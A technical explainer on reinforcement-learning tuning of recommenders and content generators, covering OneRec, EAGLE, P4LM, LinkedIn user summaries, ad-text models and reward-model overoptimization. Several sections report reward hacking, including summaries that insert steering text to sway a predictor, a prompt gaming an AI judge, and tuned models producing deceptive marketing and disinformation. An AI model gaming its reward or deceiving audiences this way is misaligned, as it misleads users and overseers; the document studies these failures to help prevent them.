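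Kuaishou's modification limits some large corrections that ordinary clipping does not. Suppose a poor video had a probability of 1% when the model proposed it, and other updates have since raised it to 5%. The ratio is 5, and because the advantage is negative, the ordinary rule uses the unclipped quantity and makes a very large correction, which can destabilise training. Kuaishou limits the ratio in these cases to slightly more than 1 + ε, so the model still learns to avoid the video but in smaller steps.

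Reinforcement learning also caused the model to generate combinations of codes that belonged to no video. Three codes with 8,192 values each allow about 550 billion combinations, far more than there are videos. When training lowers the probability of poor videos, most of that probability goes to whichever output is already most probable. Some real videos end up no more probable than invalid combinations, and the share of valid outputs fell below 50%.

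Kuaishou added a format reward to reduce invalid outputs. Training picks a few outputs, raises the probability of the valid ones and ignores the invalid ones, because penalising them would make the problem worse. When training used the five most probable of 128 outputs, the top five were soon all valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. Picking five at random instead raised overall validity to 95%. The format reward also increased watch time by 0.30%.

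Kuaishou could add other aims in the same way. OneRec had started to show more videos from content farms, so the company reduced these videos' P-Score whenever their share exceeded a limit. Exposure of these videos fell by 9.59%, with no loss of watch time.

When Kuaishou rewarded only the predicted probability of viewing, reinforcement learning increased watch time but reduced the number of videos that people watched. Training with the P-Score as a reward raised watch time in the main app by 0.21% and the number of videos watched by 0.17%, compared with the same system trained without it. But a higher reward did not guarantee a better service. In one of the experiments on predicted viewing, letting the model learn from its own latest outputs instead of the starting model's raised the predicted score by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The company attributed this to slight reward hacking.

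Kuaishou tested the complete system for a week on 5% of its traffic. The table shows the change in time spent in the app.

| Version and comparison | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec alone, against the existing system | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| OneRec with its best outputs chosen by the reward model, against the existing system | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| The same, against the existing system without stored recommendations | +0.20% | +0.55% |

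On its own, the tuned model only matched the older system, and likes fell by 2.0% in the main app and 2.6% in Kuaishou Lite. Most of the gain came from generating many videos and using the reward model to choose among them. At busy times, the older system showed some users recommendations stored from earlier requests, and OneRec replaced only those. The last row is the fairest comparison because it compares OneRec with fresh recommendations from the older system. It shows that more than half of the headline improvement came from making fresh recommendations, which the older system could also do at a higher cost. In this comparison, likes in Kuaishou Lite were 1.7% lower with OneRec, even though people spent more time in the app.

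## Fine-tuning a model that writes recommendations or new content

When the film service tunes a model that only picks films, the model can raise the average predicted rating only by recommending different films, but a model that also writes the descriptions can raise it by changing the wording. Suppose the rating predictor takes each description as input, and the average predicted rating rises from 3.5 to 4.0 stars during tuning. The service then scores the same recommendations again with one neutral description per film and gets an average of 3.6. Only 0.1 of the 0.5-star increase came from recommending different films, and the rest came from the writing, which may not make subscribers enjoy the films any more.

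Scoring new descriptions is also harder than scoring a fixed list of films. The service can score all 5,000 films and look for suspicious results, but nobody can list every possible description. A latent factor model can't score a new text until something converts the text into factors. MovieLens members rated films rather than descriptions, so their ratings provide no direct evidence of how wording affects people.

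### EAGLE: editing a film to suit a user

Google's EAGLE describes films that nobody has made. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding-Aligned Language Models*, wanted to find content gaps, meaning items that users would value but that don't exist yet, and describe them to people who might create them. The method has six steps:

1. Matrix factorisation turns the 25 million ratings in a MovieLens dataset into a list of numbers, or vector, for each of 162,541 users and 62,423 films. The dot product of two vectors is the predicted rating.
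2. Gemini Ultra, a large Google language model, writes a plot for each film, with five reasons to like it and five to dislike it.
3. A smaller language model, the encoder, learns to predict a film's vector from this text.
4. Gemini Ultra lists 100 possible changes to each film, half of them personalised to a user.
5. Another small model, the agent, picks a change and Gemini Ultra rewrites the film. They do this five times.
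6. The encoder converts the final text into a vector, which determines the agent's reward.

The reward is

user vector · film vector + λ × (total distance to the three nearest existing films)

where λ sets how much novelty counts. In the two-factor example from the background section, *Titanic* had a seriousness of 0.5 and its match with Joe's taste was worth 0.2 stars. If the agent turned it into a comedy with a seriousness of −0.1, the match would rise to 0.44. The agent would also earn something for the distance between the comedy and existing films.

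The researchers compared EAGLE with a decoder-based method that works in the opposite direction. It first searches near an existing film for the vector with the highest reward, and then a language model trained to turn vectors into text describes the film at that point.

124 paid raters read an original film description and a generated one in random order, without knowing which was which. They judged each pair once on behalf of a MovieLens user, using a written profile of that user's tastes, and once for themselves. The table gives the predicted utility (the score from the reward formula) and the share of raters who preferred the generated film.

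| Method | Predicted utility | Preferred for the MovieLens user | Preferred for the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.57 | 31% | 37% |
| Agent before reinforcement learning, trained on the best single changes | 0.58 | 62% | 60% |
| The same agent after reinforcement learning | 0.69 | 71% | 69% |
| Agent before reinforcement learning, trained on a varied set of changes | 0.51 | 51% | 67% |
| The same agent after reinforcement learning | 0.74 | 76% | 74% |

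The decoder and the first agent had almost the same predicted utility, yet raters chose the agent's films twice as often. If each percentage comes from 124 judgements, its margin of error is at most 9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute the decoder's failure to vectors that correspond to no possible film. The dot product still gives such a vector a score, but the decoder never learned to describe it. EAGLE avoids this problem because it always starts from a text and calculates the vector from it.

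Predicted utility was a better guide to raters' preferences when the researchers compared EAGLE's agents before and after training, but it failed again when they changed the model that carries out the edits. An agent trained and tested with Gemini Ultra had a predicted utility of 0.80, and 74% of raters preferred its films for the MovieLens user. Another agent, trained with the smaller Gemini Pro and tested with GPT-4, scored 0.65, but 86% preferred its films. Perhaps GPT-4 wrote more attractive descriptions, and there is no reason to expect vectors made from film ratings to capture that quality.

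The benefit also depended on the original film's rating. Predicted utility rose by about 30% for films rated 1 to 3 and fell by about 5% for those rated 4 or 5. The researchers attribute this to the upper limit of the rating scale, described earlier. They suggest proposing a new film only if its predicted utility exceeds the original's. This would remove the predicted losses, but some of the remaining gains would still be prediction errors.

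A more basic problem is that the distance term rewards the agent for moving away from existing films, which are the only ones with ratings. The encoder's most important predictions are therefore for films far from the rated ones, where there is the least evidence to support them. The human evaluation is reassuring about five edits, but the raters only read descriptions, so it is unknown whether anyone would enjoy the films.

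### P4LM: four rewards for an endorsement

An earlier Google system, P4LM, recommends existing films, so its text can get facts about them wrong. Jeong, Chow and colleagues trained it to write a short endorsement from a film's description and vectors representing the film and the user (*Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The reward is a weighted sum of four scores, minus a KL penalty.

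| Score | What it is meant to measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A classifier's probability that the film's description implies the endorsement | 2.0 |
| Appeal | How compelling the endorsement is, learned from pairs of texts | 0.1 |
| Personalisation | How well it suits the user, also learned from pairs | 1.0 |
| Preference relevance | How similar it is to the user's written preferences that bear on the film | 1.0 |

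The scores are on different scales, so their weights alone don't show how much each one matters. Precision is a probability with a weight of 2, so it can add at most 2 points to the reward. The personalisation score rose by 6.3 points between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training. If the published scores are on the scale used in training, personalisation had far more influence than precision despite having half the weight.

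The personalisation score also relies on the assumption that an endorsement written for a user is more personalised than the film's plain description, which let the researchers build training pairs without human labels. A model could learn to tell the two apart by tone alone, without learning anything about the user.

To see what each score contributed, the researchers trained a separate version on each score alone and had people rate the results. Each cell below gives the reward model's score, followed by the average human rating.

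| Trained only on | Precision | Personalisation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.76 / 4.18 | −11.23 / 3.92 | −0.64 / 4.36 |
| Personalisation | 0.47 / 4.33 | −0.77 / 3.96 | 8.62 / 4.05 |
| Appeal | 0.52 / 4.53 | −6.40 / 3.94 | 6.05 / 4.43 |
| Preference relevance | 0.50 / 4.44 | −10.61 / 3.93 | 0.72 / 4.39 |

The version trained on personalisation had a model score for personalisation more than 10 points above that of the version trained on precision, but their human ratings for personalisation differed by only 0.04, less than the margin of error. It also had the highest model score for appeal, above even the version trained on appeal, but people found it the least appealing of the four. The version trained on precision had the highest model score for precision but the lowest human rating for it.

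Jeong and colleagues suspect reward hacking and recommend combining several rewards so that each makes the others harder to exploit. The full model improved on three of the four scores, with precision rising from 0.54 to 0.71. But those scores come from the models that supplied the reward, so we can't tell from them whether the combination fixed the problem. The researchers also point out that a text can get a high precision score by copying the source or containing hardly any information. This might explain the poor human rating, but a classifier that missed real errors would produce the same pattern.

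### Writing about the user

A language model can also write a summary of the user for another model to read. The film service could turn Joe's history into a paragraph about his tastes and judge it by how well the second model uses it to predict what he watches next. Joe could read and correct the paragraph himself, which he can't do with a list of factors.

LangPTune, described by Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*, works this way. A language model writes a profile from four past purchases and their reviews, and a ranking model sorts the catalogue by similarity to the profile. The reward is higher the nearer the user's actual next item is to the top. For two profiles of the same user, training minimises

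[ (reward A − reward B) − (1/η) × (ln(new A / old A) − ln(new B / old B)) ]²

where "new" and "old" are a profile's probabilities after and before the update, and η controls how far they can move. If profile A puts the right film first, it earns 1, and if profile B puts it third, it earns 0.5. With η = 1, training aims to increase A's probability relative to B's by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The formula resembles direct preference optimisation but also uses the size of the difference.

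The system also trains the ranking model, alternating with the profile writer. On Amazon films, with Llama 3 as the writer, a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.023 to 0.038 when the researchers trained only the writer, to 0.046 with only the ranking model trained, and to 0.049 with both trained. A ranking model that read the purchase history directly reached 0.054, so using the readable profile reduced accuracy somewhat.

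Two models that train together could end up with profiles that work well for the ranking model but mean little to a person. The KL penalty discourages this. Gao, Dai and colleagues also tested for it by showing people a profile and asking which of two films the user would watch next. People were right 58.9% of the time with profiles from the trained model and 54.7% of the time with profiles from the untrained one. GPT-4 was right 76.7% and 73.3% of the time. The difference for people could be due to chance, but there is no sign that training made the profiles harder to understand. The test doesn't show that everything in a profile is true.

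LinkedIn uses a similar method to summarise its members for job recommendations. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a small language model condenses about 5,000 tokens of profile text, searches and job applications into a summary. A larger, fixed model reads only the summary and a new job posting, and predicts whether the member will apply. LinkedIn already knows whether the member applied, so the reward can compare the prediction with the actual outcome.

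The researchers tried two ways of doing so. In one, a correct prediction earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The other uses log-probabilities:

reward = ln P(yes) − ln P(no) if the member applied, and the negative of this if not

If the member applied and the predicted probability of yes was 80%, the log-probability reward is 1.4. At 99%, it is 4.6. The simple reward is 1 in both cases, while the log-probability reward keeps rising with confidence after the prediction is already right.

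The model trained on log-probabilities wrote summaries that focused on the member's recent activity and left out much of the rest. One example, based on synthetic data, included what amounted to an instruction to the predictor: "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high". The facts about the member were the same, but the wording could now steer the predictor towards a particular answer. A language-model judge rated these summaries 84.7% for accuracy and 75% for conciseness, against 89.5% and 94% with the simple reward. Coverage of the sources scored almost the same, at 80.1% and 80.7%, so the judge seems to have missed the narrower focus that the researchers noticed when they read the summaries.

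Other problems needed explicit penalties. Without a limit, the summaries grew rapidly, because a longer text has more chances to include something the predictor rewards. The researchers asked for two or three sentences and subtracted 0.00001 × (length − 150)² for summaries over 150 tokens. A summary of 250 tokens loses 0.1 and one of 450 loses 0.9, nearly the whole reward for a correct prediction. The model also tended to add a second paragraph listing jobs the member might want, which the sources did not always support. LinkedIn now gives any summary with more than one paragraph a reward of −1.

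Twenty LinkedIn employees volunteered to rate summaries of themselves for factual accuracy and gave them an average of 4.05 out of 5. The group was small, but its members knew the facts better than any outside rater could. In a two-week live test of job search, applications were 1.2% higher than with a ranking system that used handcrafted features.

Improving predictions can still conflict with factual accuracy. Given only a teacher's current role and education, the model added likely skills such as public speaking and Microsoft Office, which the member had never claimed. Arora and colleagues present this as a way to fill gaps in sparse profiles, and it probably helps the predictor.

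### Learning from the descriptions people saw

A film service that already displays generated descriptions can learn from the clicks they get, but the log covers only the description each person saw. If Joe ignored a description that stressed the romance in *Titanic*, the service doesn't know whether he would have clicked on one about the shipwreck.

*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a fixed language model. A small model chooses a prompt, such as a keyword to emphasise, and the language model writes the description. This takes less compute than fine-tuning and preserves the language model's safety training.

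One way to use the log is to train a reward predictor that fills in the missing reactions. This introduces bias if the predictor is wrong about prompts that rarely appear. The other way is to reweight the real reactions, much like the earlier correction for missing ratings. If the old system used a prompt 1% of the time and the new one would use it 50% of the time, each logged click on that prompt counts 50 times, so a few chance clicks can dominate the result.

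The paper's method reweights groups of similar descriptions instead of individual prompts. If a group made up 20% of the old system's output and would make up 60% of the new system's, its weight is only 3. Wider groups make the estimate steadier but treat descriptions as equivalent when people may react to them differently.

With 1,000 prompts and 50,000 simulated log entries, the method improved the reward about five times as much as the alternatives did on average. But the clicks came from a simulator trained on MovieLens ratings paired with descriptions that a language model wrote later and no MovieLens member had seen. The experiment shows that the method works well with a sparse log, but not that real people would like its descriptions.

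### Advertisements and clicks

Advertising provides better evidence about wording, because advertisers often run several texts with the same picture and audience. A difference in clicks then comes from the text or from chance, not from the product.

Meta used such records to train AdLlama, which rewrites advertisers' texts on Facebook. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) collected about 7 million pairs of human-written texts, each text with at least 2,000 views. They trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click rate. The model was right about 57% of the time on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Many pairs probably had click rates too close for any model to order reliably.

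Meta chose the pairwise version because a model that predicted the click rate itself was worse at ordering similar texts. A service with a rating target would face a harder choice, because pairwise scores have no fixed zero point.

Even this weak reward model was useful as long as training didn't optimize for its score too heavily. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the score, but after a certain number of steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Meta added KL and length penalties, tracked training with a second reward model trained on different data, and had people compare a small number of texts before choosing which version of the model to keep.

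In a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers, those with AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher than those with a model trained only by imitation (about 3.3% versus 3.1%). They also created 18.5% more text variations. Advertisers had to select each text before anyone else saw it and presumably rejected the worst ones, so the result applies to the model combined with human selection. Meta calls clicks a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal.

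*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba trained a model to write product titles for a shopping site, using observed clicks without a reward model. Titles from an untuned model got 9.8% fewer clicks than human-written ones. The researchers then paired successful generated titles with the human titles they had beaten and applied direct preference optimisation. The first model trained this way still beat the human title for only 42.1% of products.

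The trouble was that click rates measured from few views are noisy. A title with a true click rate of 3% would get three clicks in 100 views on average, but one or five would be unremarkable. Models trained on products with at most 100 views ordered new pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500 views.

The researchers improved the candidate titles by having the model imitate successful titles for similar products. They also ran every comparison twice, on separate groups of shoppers. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger gain in clicks, and half weight to pairs where the generated title did not do better in both groups. In a two-week test on new products, the resulting titles got 4.8% more clicks than human ones, compared with 3.5% for ordinary direct preference optimisation on the same data. Across the whole platform, the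 gain was 1.1%. A service that forecasts its benefits from a short test should allow for a similar drop.

More clicks can come from clearer titles or from false promises. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The figures may not carry over to a real shop, because simulated customers can't return a disappointing product, but a reward based only on clicks also fails to account for disappointment after the click.

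Researchers have tried several ways to limit exaggeration in headlines. Xu, Wu and colleagues (*Clickbait?*, 2019) used a learned sensationalism score as the reward. Maximising it produced unnatural phrases, so they mixed in ordinary imitation training and adjusted the balance automatically. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and steers it with two smaller models while it writes. One favours engaging wording, the other penalises clickbait, and an editor can change the strength of each without retraining. The second model's clickbait examples came from a language model, so it may be less effective against tricks that people invent.

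### Checking generated text

The film service can check facts by splitting each description into claims and comparing them with the film's record. *Beyond Quality* (2025), a project on advertising headlines, uses a classifier like P4LM's to judge whether headlines are faithful to their source. A classifier that also supplied the reward is a poor independent check, because training rewarded the model for false texts that the classifier approved. The service should keep a separate classifier for testing and have people verify a sample. It should also look for omissions, which a classifier that checks only the claims in the text would miss. For example, "A moving love story set at sea" is true of a three-hour film that ends in mass drowning, but it leaves out the length and the deaths.

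Human raters should compare two descriptions of the same film, one from the starting model and one from the tuned model, shown in random order, and choose the more useful one. If raters truly prefer one model's descriptions 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50%. Raters may favour exaggerated descriptions, so the service also needs ratings from subscribers who have watched the film. Even those ratings can be misleading if the description influences them.

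The remaining check is how far a text lies from the predictor's training data. In the chatbot experiments described earlier, a reward model became less reliable on answers with unusual wording, and EAGLE's distance term encourages unfamiliar films. The service can measure the risk by, for example, training an encoder without any westerns and then testing how well it predicts the ratings subscribers have already given to westerns. Suppose the average error is 0.7 stars for films close to the training data and 1.2 for the most distant ones. The service could then cap the distance where errors become unacceptable, instead of rewarding the agent for going further. This works for invented films only if their descriptions resemble those of real ones, so the encoder's test set should include descriptions by several writers and language models.

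## When the predicted rating rises and the recommendations get worse

A predictor can be right on average and still overrate the films it ranks highest. Suppose Joe's true ratings for the films in the catalogue average 3.5 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The predictor adds a random error to each rating, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4. The film with the highest predicted rating will usually have a positive error, so its predicted rating will be higher than Joe's true rating.

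| Films compared | Predicted rating of the top film | True rating of the top film |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

The predicted ratings have a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. The highest of 100 predictions is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which gives 4.9. Errors account for half of the variance in the predicted ratings, so half of the top film's margin above the average is due to error, and its true rating is about 4.2. A perfect predictor would have found a film that Joe would rate 4.5.

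Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed ratings and errors:

average true rating = mean + (predicted rating − mean) × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the fraction at the end would be four fifths instead of a half. The best of 100 films would then have a predicted rating of 4.6 and a true rating of 4.4. The more accurate predictor selects a better film but gives it a lower predicted rating, so a service that compared predictors by their predicted ratings after tuning would pick the worse one.

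### Why calibration helps less after tuning

Calibration can correct this kind of overestimate. In the example, the service would learn from its log to move every predicted rating halfway towards 3.5, which turns 4.9 into 4.2. The correction works as long as the recommendations resemble the logged films. Suppose tuning shifts them towards obscure films, which are just as good on average, but the predictor's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.8. Obscure films predicted at 4.9 then have a true average of only 3.8, while the old correction still gives 4.2.

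*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) measured the problem in online advertising, using predicted click rates rather than star ratings. A log covers only the advertisements that the system chose to show, but the system chooses from a much larger pool. To imitate this mismatch, the researchers removed many of the most likely clicks from the test data. Among the 2% of advertisements with the highest predicted click rates, predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks by 3.2%. Four standard calibration methods reduced the excess to between 1.6% and 2.3%.

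Their own remedy needs no clicks from the new pool. They train the model a second time with a different random seed, measure how much the two versions disagree about the new advertisements, and move the predictions towards the average accordingly. This correction alone left an error of −0.4%, too small to distinguish from zero. But two versions trained on the same data also share mistakes, which the method can't detect.

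The method applies one rule to all predictions, so their order stays the same. Fan and colleagues suggest correcting groups of items separately, which can change the ranking. Suppose a well-known film has a predicted rating of 4.4, and the errors for well-known films have a standard deviation of 0.2. Its corrected rating is 4.2, which puts it ahead of the obscure film at 3.8.

### The rise and fall of true quality

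Random errors of this kind make the true gain smaller than the predicted one, but they don't make the recommendations worse. In the table above, the true rating keeps rising along with the predicted rating. True ratings usually fall only when the errors follow a pattern that training can exploit.

Perhaps very long films have high ratings in the log because mainly celebrated directors get to make them. The predictor would then learn to add half a star for length, and training would make the recommender more likely to suggest long films in general, including dull ones that few people chose and nobody rated. Reward models for chatbots similarly overrate long answers and an agreeable tone, according to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025).

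The standard picture of what happens next comes from experiments by Gao and colleagues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model for a small reward model's score and used the large one's score as the measure of true quality.

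The small model's score kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true quality followed these formulas:

best-of-n selection: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly errors reduce it later. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, selection works best at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and the gain falls to zero at d = 4. The researchers devised the selection formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

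Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also estimated, under simplifying assumptions, that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model several times during tuning would postpone the fall but not reduce selection error. The experiments used the large reward model in place of people, so they leave out any gap between what people rate highly and what satisfies them.

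Coste, Anwar and colleagues later repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and found that using a group of reward models could largely prevent the fall in true quality. In Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of best-of-n selection, mentioned earlier, true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

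### Three ways to optimise, two flawed scorers

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows how the result depends on where the errors are, using an exact calculation with five possible outputs and no language model.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
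| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two outputs that the starting model rarely produces. Scorer B overrates the starting model's most common output, which is worthless. On the film service, scorer A would be like a predictor that overrates obscure films, and scorer B like one that overrates a blockbuster the starting model recommends to everybody.

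Wahi optimises for each scorer in three ways. The first represents training a model's weights. It uses the formula for the best solution under a KL penalty, given in the section on models that pick items, and gradually weakens the penalty. The second is selection, which takes the highest-scoring of up to 4,096 outputs. The third represents rewriting a prompt by shifting probability along a single fixed direction, towards output e or output a, up to a limit. The starting model's average true quality is 0.31, and the results are as follows.

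| Method | Scorer A, at the peak | Scorer A, at the end | Scorer B, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With scorer A, training and selection produce the familiar rise and fall in recommendation quality, while the limit on how far prompting can move the model prevents most of the fall. With scorer B, quality falls from the start under all three methods. Limiting how far a model can move therefore protects it from scorer errors far from its starting behaviour, but not from those close to it.

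Real prompts can also exploit a scorer without any fall in quality. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge rated highly. The system became no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task.

### Scores from a conventional recommender

The two October 2025 projects in the background section whose accuracy fell took their rewards from SASRec, a conventional neural network that predicts a user's next item from recent history. SASRec outputs next-item scores rather than predicted star ratings.

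In *MiniOneRec*, Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to output three-code identifiers for Amazon products. After supervised fine-tuning, the model proposed 16 products for each user, and the usual reward depended on whether a product was the one the user chose next. When the researchers used SASRec's scores for part of the reward, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell considerably. They suspect reward hacking but did not test this further, and they show the result only as a chart.

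Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced ReRe in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to write the title of the next product, while software blocked any title that was not in the catalogue. They used two datasets, one with 3,685 industrial and scientific products and the other with 11,251 toys and games. The table gives the hit rate at 10 for four rewards, with SASRec itself for comparison.

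| Reward | Industrial products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match plus a rank-aware penalty | 17.07% | 11.25% |
| Exact match | 17.05% | 10.86% |
| Similarity in meaning to the chosen product | 5.87% | 5.56% |
| SASRec's score | 8.89% | 4.37% |
| (SASRec itself) | 10.88% | 5.81% |

The reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall, both with the similarity reward and with SASRec's score. The model trained on SASRec's scores also ended up less accurate than SASRec. If the only problem had been that the scores were mediocre, the tuned model should have been about as accurate as SASRec. Perhaps training concentrated on the few products with the highest scores and neglected the rest of the list.

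The hit rate with SASRec's scores was at most about half the hit rate with exact matching. A lower hit rate does not prove that users would have been less satisfied, because the model might have recommended products they would have liked even more than the ones they chose, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The best model in the table had skipped supervised fine-tuning, although an earlier section described skipping it as unworkable. Blocking invalid titles probably made it easier for the model to find a right answer by chance. On a third dataset, of local businesses on Yelp, the model did need supervised fine-tuning first.

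### Exact matches and rank-aware penalties

An exact-match reward is hard to hack because a model can earn it only by naming the item that the user chose. But the reward is sparse. Even the best model above named the right industrial product among ten for only 17% of test users. Training used 16 proposals per user, which helps a little, but most groups of 16 probably still contained no right answer, so the model learned nothing from them. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy improved steadily as they raised the number of proposals from 4 to 32, though each proposal takes computing time.

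Their rank-aware penalty gives wrong answers different rewards. The raw penalty for the item in position k of the model's own ranking is 1 / ln(k + 1), and the researchers scale the penalties in each group so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model ranks four films for Joe, and he watched the second. The rewards are −0.52, 1, −0.26 and −0.22, so the wrong film the model was most confident about gets the largest penalty.

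If Joe watched none of the four, the rewards are −0.39, −0.25, −0.20 and −0.17. The model then learns only to be less confident in the items it ranks highest, whether or not Joe would have liked them. On the industrial products, the penalty improved a score for placing the right item high in the list by 3%, but it hardly changed the hit rate.

Both rewards are based on choices rather than satisfaction. The film service could count a match only if the subscriber gave the film at least 4 stars. If half of the watched films are rated that highly, this would halve the number of groups that contain a right answer. The service also can't use exact matches to determine whether its recommendations average 4.0 stars, so matching works better as a check on the predicted rating, or as a second term in the reward, than as a replacement.

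### Valid identifiers for irrelevant products

*GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender for the homepage of JD's shopping app. Its reward comes from a model that gives each proposed product a preference score between 0 and 1, rather than a star rating. The researchers found that the recommender could earn rewards by producing valid but irrelevant code combinations, so they set the reward to zero unless the product's relevance exceeds a small threshold.

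The recommender was trained on a month of data from the company's platform, about 560 million user sequences in all, with the last day held out for testing. The table compares versions with and without the gate. Some versions also kept training on products that users had clicked or ordered, which is labelled "imitation" in the table.

| Training | Hit rate at 50 | Preference score of the first product | Invalid identifiers |
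|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only (the starting model) | 71.9% | 0.103 | 4.96% |
| GRPO with the gate | 72.5% | 0.118 | 6.03% |
| GRPO with the gate and imitation | 74.4% | 0.121 | 2.68% |
| GRPO without the gate | 69.8% | 0.105 | 1.75% |
| GRPO with imitation but no gate | 70.2% | 0.107 | 1.96% |

Without the gate, the preference score rose a little, but the hit rate fell below the starting model's. Invalid identifiers also became rarer, so a developer who monitored only the reward and the share of valid outputs would have thought training was going well. The gated versions did better on both reward and accuracy.

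A gate depends on a relevance score, which a model can learn to exploit too. The gate also treats all recommendations above the threshold alike. A low threshold excludes absurd recommendations but lets mediocre ones through, while a high one could bring back the sparseness of exact matching.

GenRec also anchors its rewards to observed behaviour. If the user clicked or ordered one of the proposed products, GenRec raises that product's reward to the highest in its group. Suppose four products have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the user ordered the last one. Its reward rises to 0.8, so training no longer treats it as the worst of the four. Anchoring works only in groups that contain such a product, but training can still use the scores in the other groups. GenRec does not test anchoring separately. The film service should anchor only to films that subscribers rated highly, because Joe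 may have clicked on a film and hated it.

GenRec replaces the KL penalty with imitation, which pulls the model towards what users did instead of towards the starting model. With the gate in place, imitation raised the hit rate by almost two percentage points. Its weakness is that users could only choose from what the old system showed them.

In a month-long live test, the supervised model increased clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% compared with JD's existing system. The version with reinforcement learning and all the safeguards increased them by 9.5% and 8.7%, so most of the improvement came from supervised training.

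### Better at pairs but not at recommending

Training on preference pairs can go wrong even without a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that recommenders trained on preference data can improve on their training objective while their recommendations stall or get worse.

Suppose the starting model gives Joe's preferred film a probability of 10%, the rejected film 9% and a third film, which appears in no training pair, 5%. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), the probabilities are 12%, 1% and 14%. With β = 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.09 because the gap between the preferred and rejected films has widened. But the preferred film has dropped from first place to second, behind the third film.

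Tan and colleagues observed something similar in a version of DPO that uses several rejected items. The margin between chosen and rejected items tracked accuracy poorly on the industrial products and better on toys, although accuracy on toys changed too little for that result to be conclusive.

The ICML paper's remedy, SIRIUS, adds training signals that help the model distinguish relevant from irrelevant items, so that it does not depend on a small set of comparisons. It improved recommendations on several benchmarks. Adding rejected items alone may not be enough, since *DynamicPO* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can make a recommender trained with DPO worse.

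The pairs can also be misleading. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish between poor options that look good in the data by chance and decent options that look bad, and prove that many preference methods are vulnerable to both. On the film service, a weak film with three enthusiastic ratings could become the preferred film in a pair, so building pairs from real ratings doesn't avoid selection error. The paper's method gradually adjusts the labels of untrustworthy pairs to reduce their influence on training.

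### Several predictors instead of one

If five predictors make different errors, they are unlikely to all overrate the same film. How the service combines their predictions can change which film ranks first.

| Film | Five predicted ratings | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9, 4.8, 4.7, 3.7, 3.4 | 4.30 | 3.4 | 4.11 |
| B | 4.3, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2, 4.1 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.20 |

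Film A has the higher average rating, but film B scores higher under both of the more cautious rules. One takes the lowest rating, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement.

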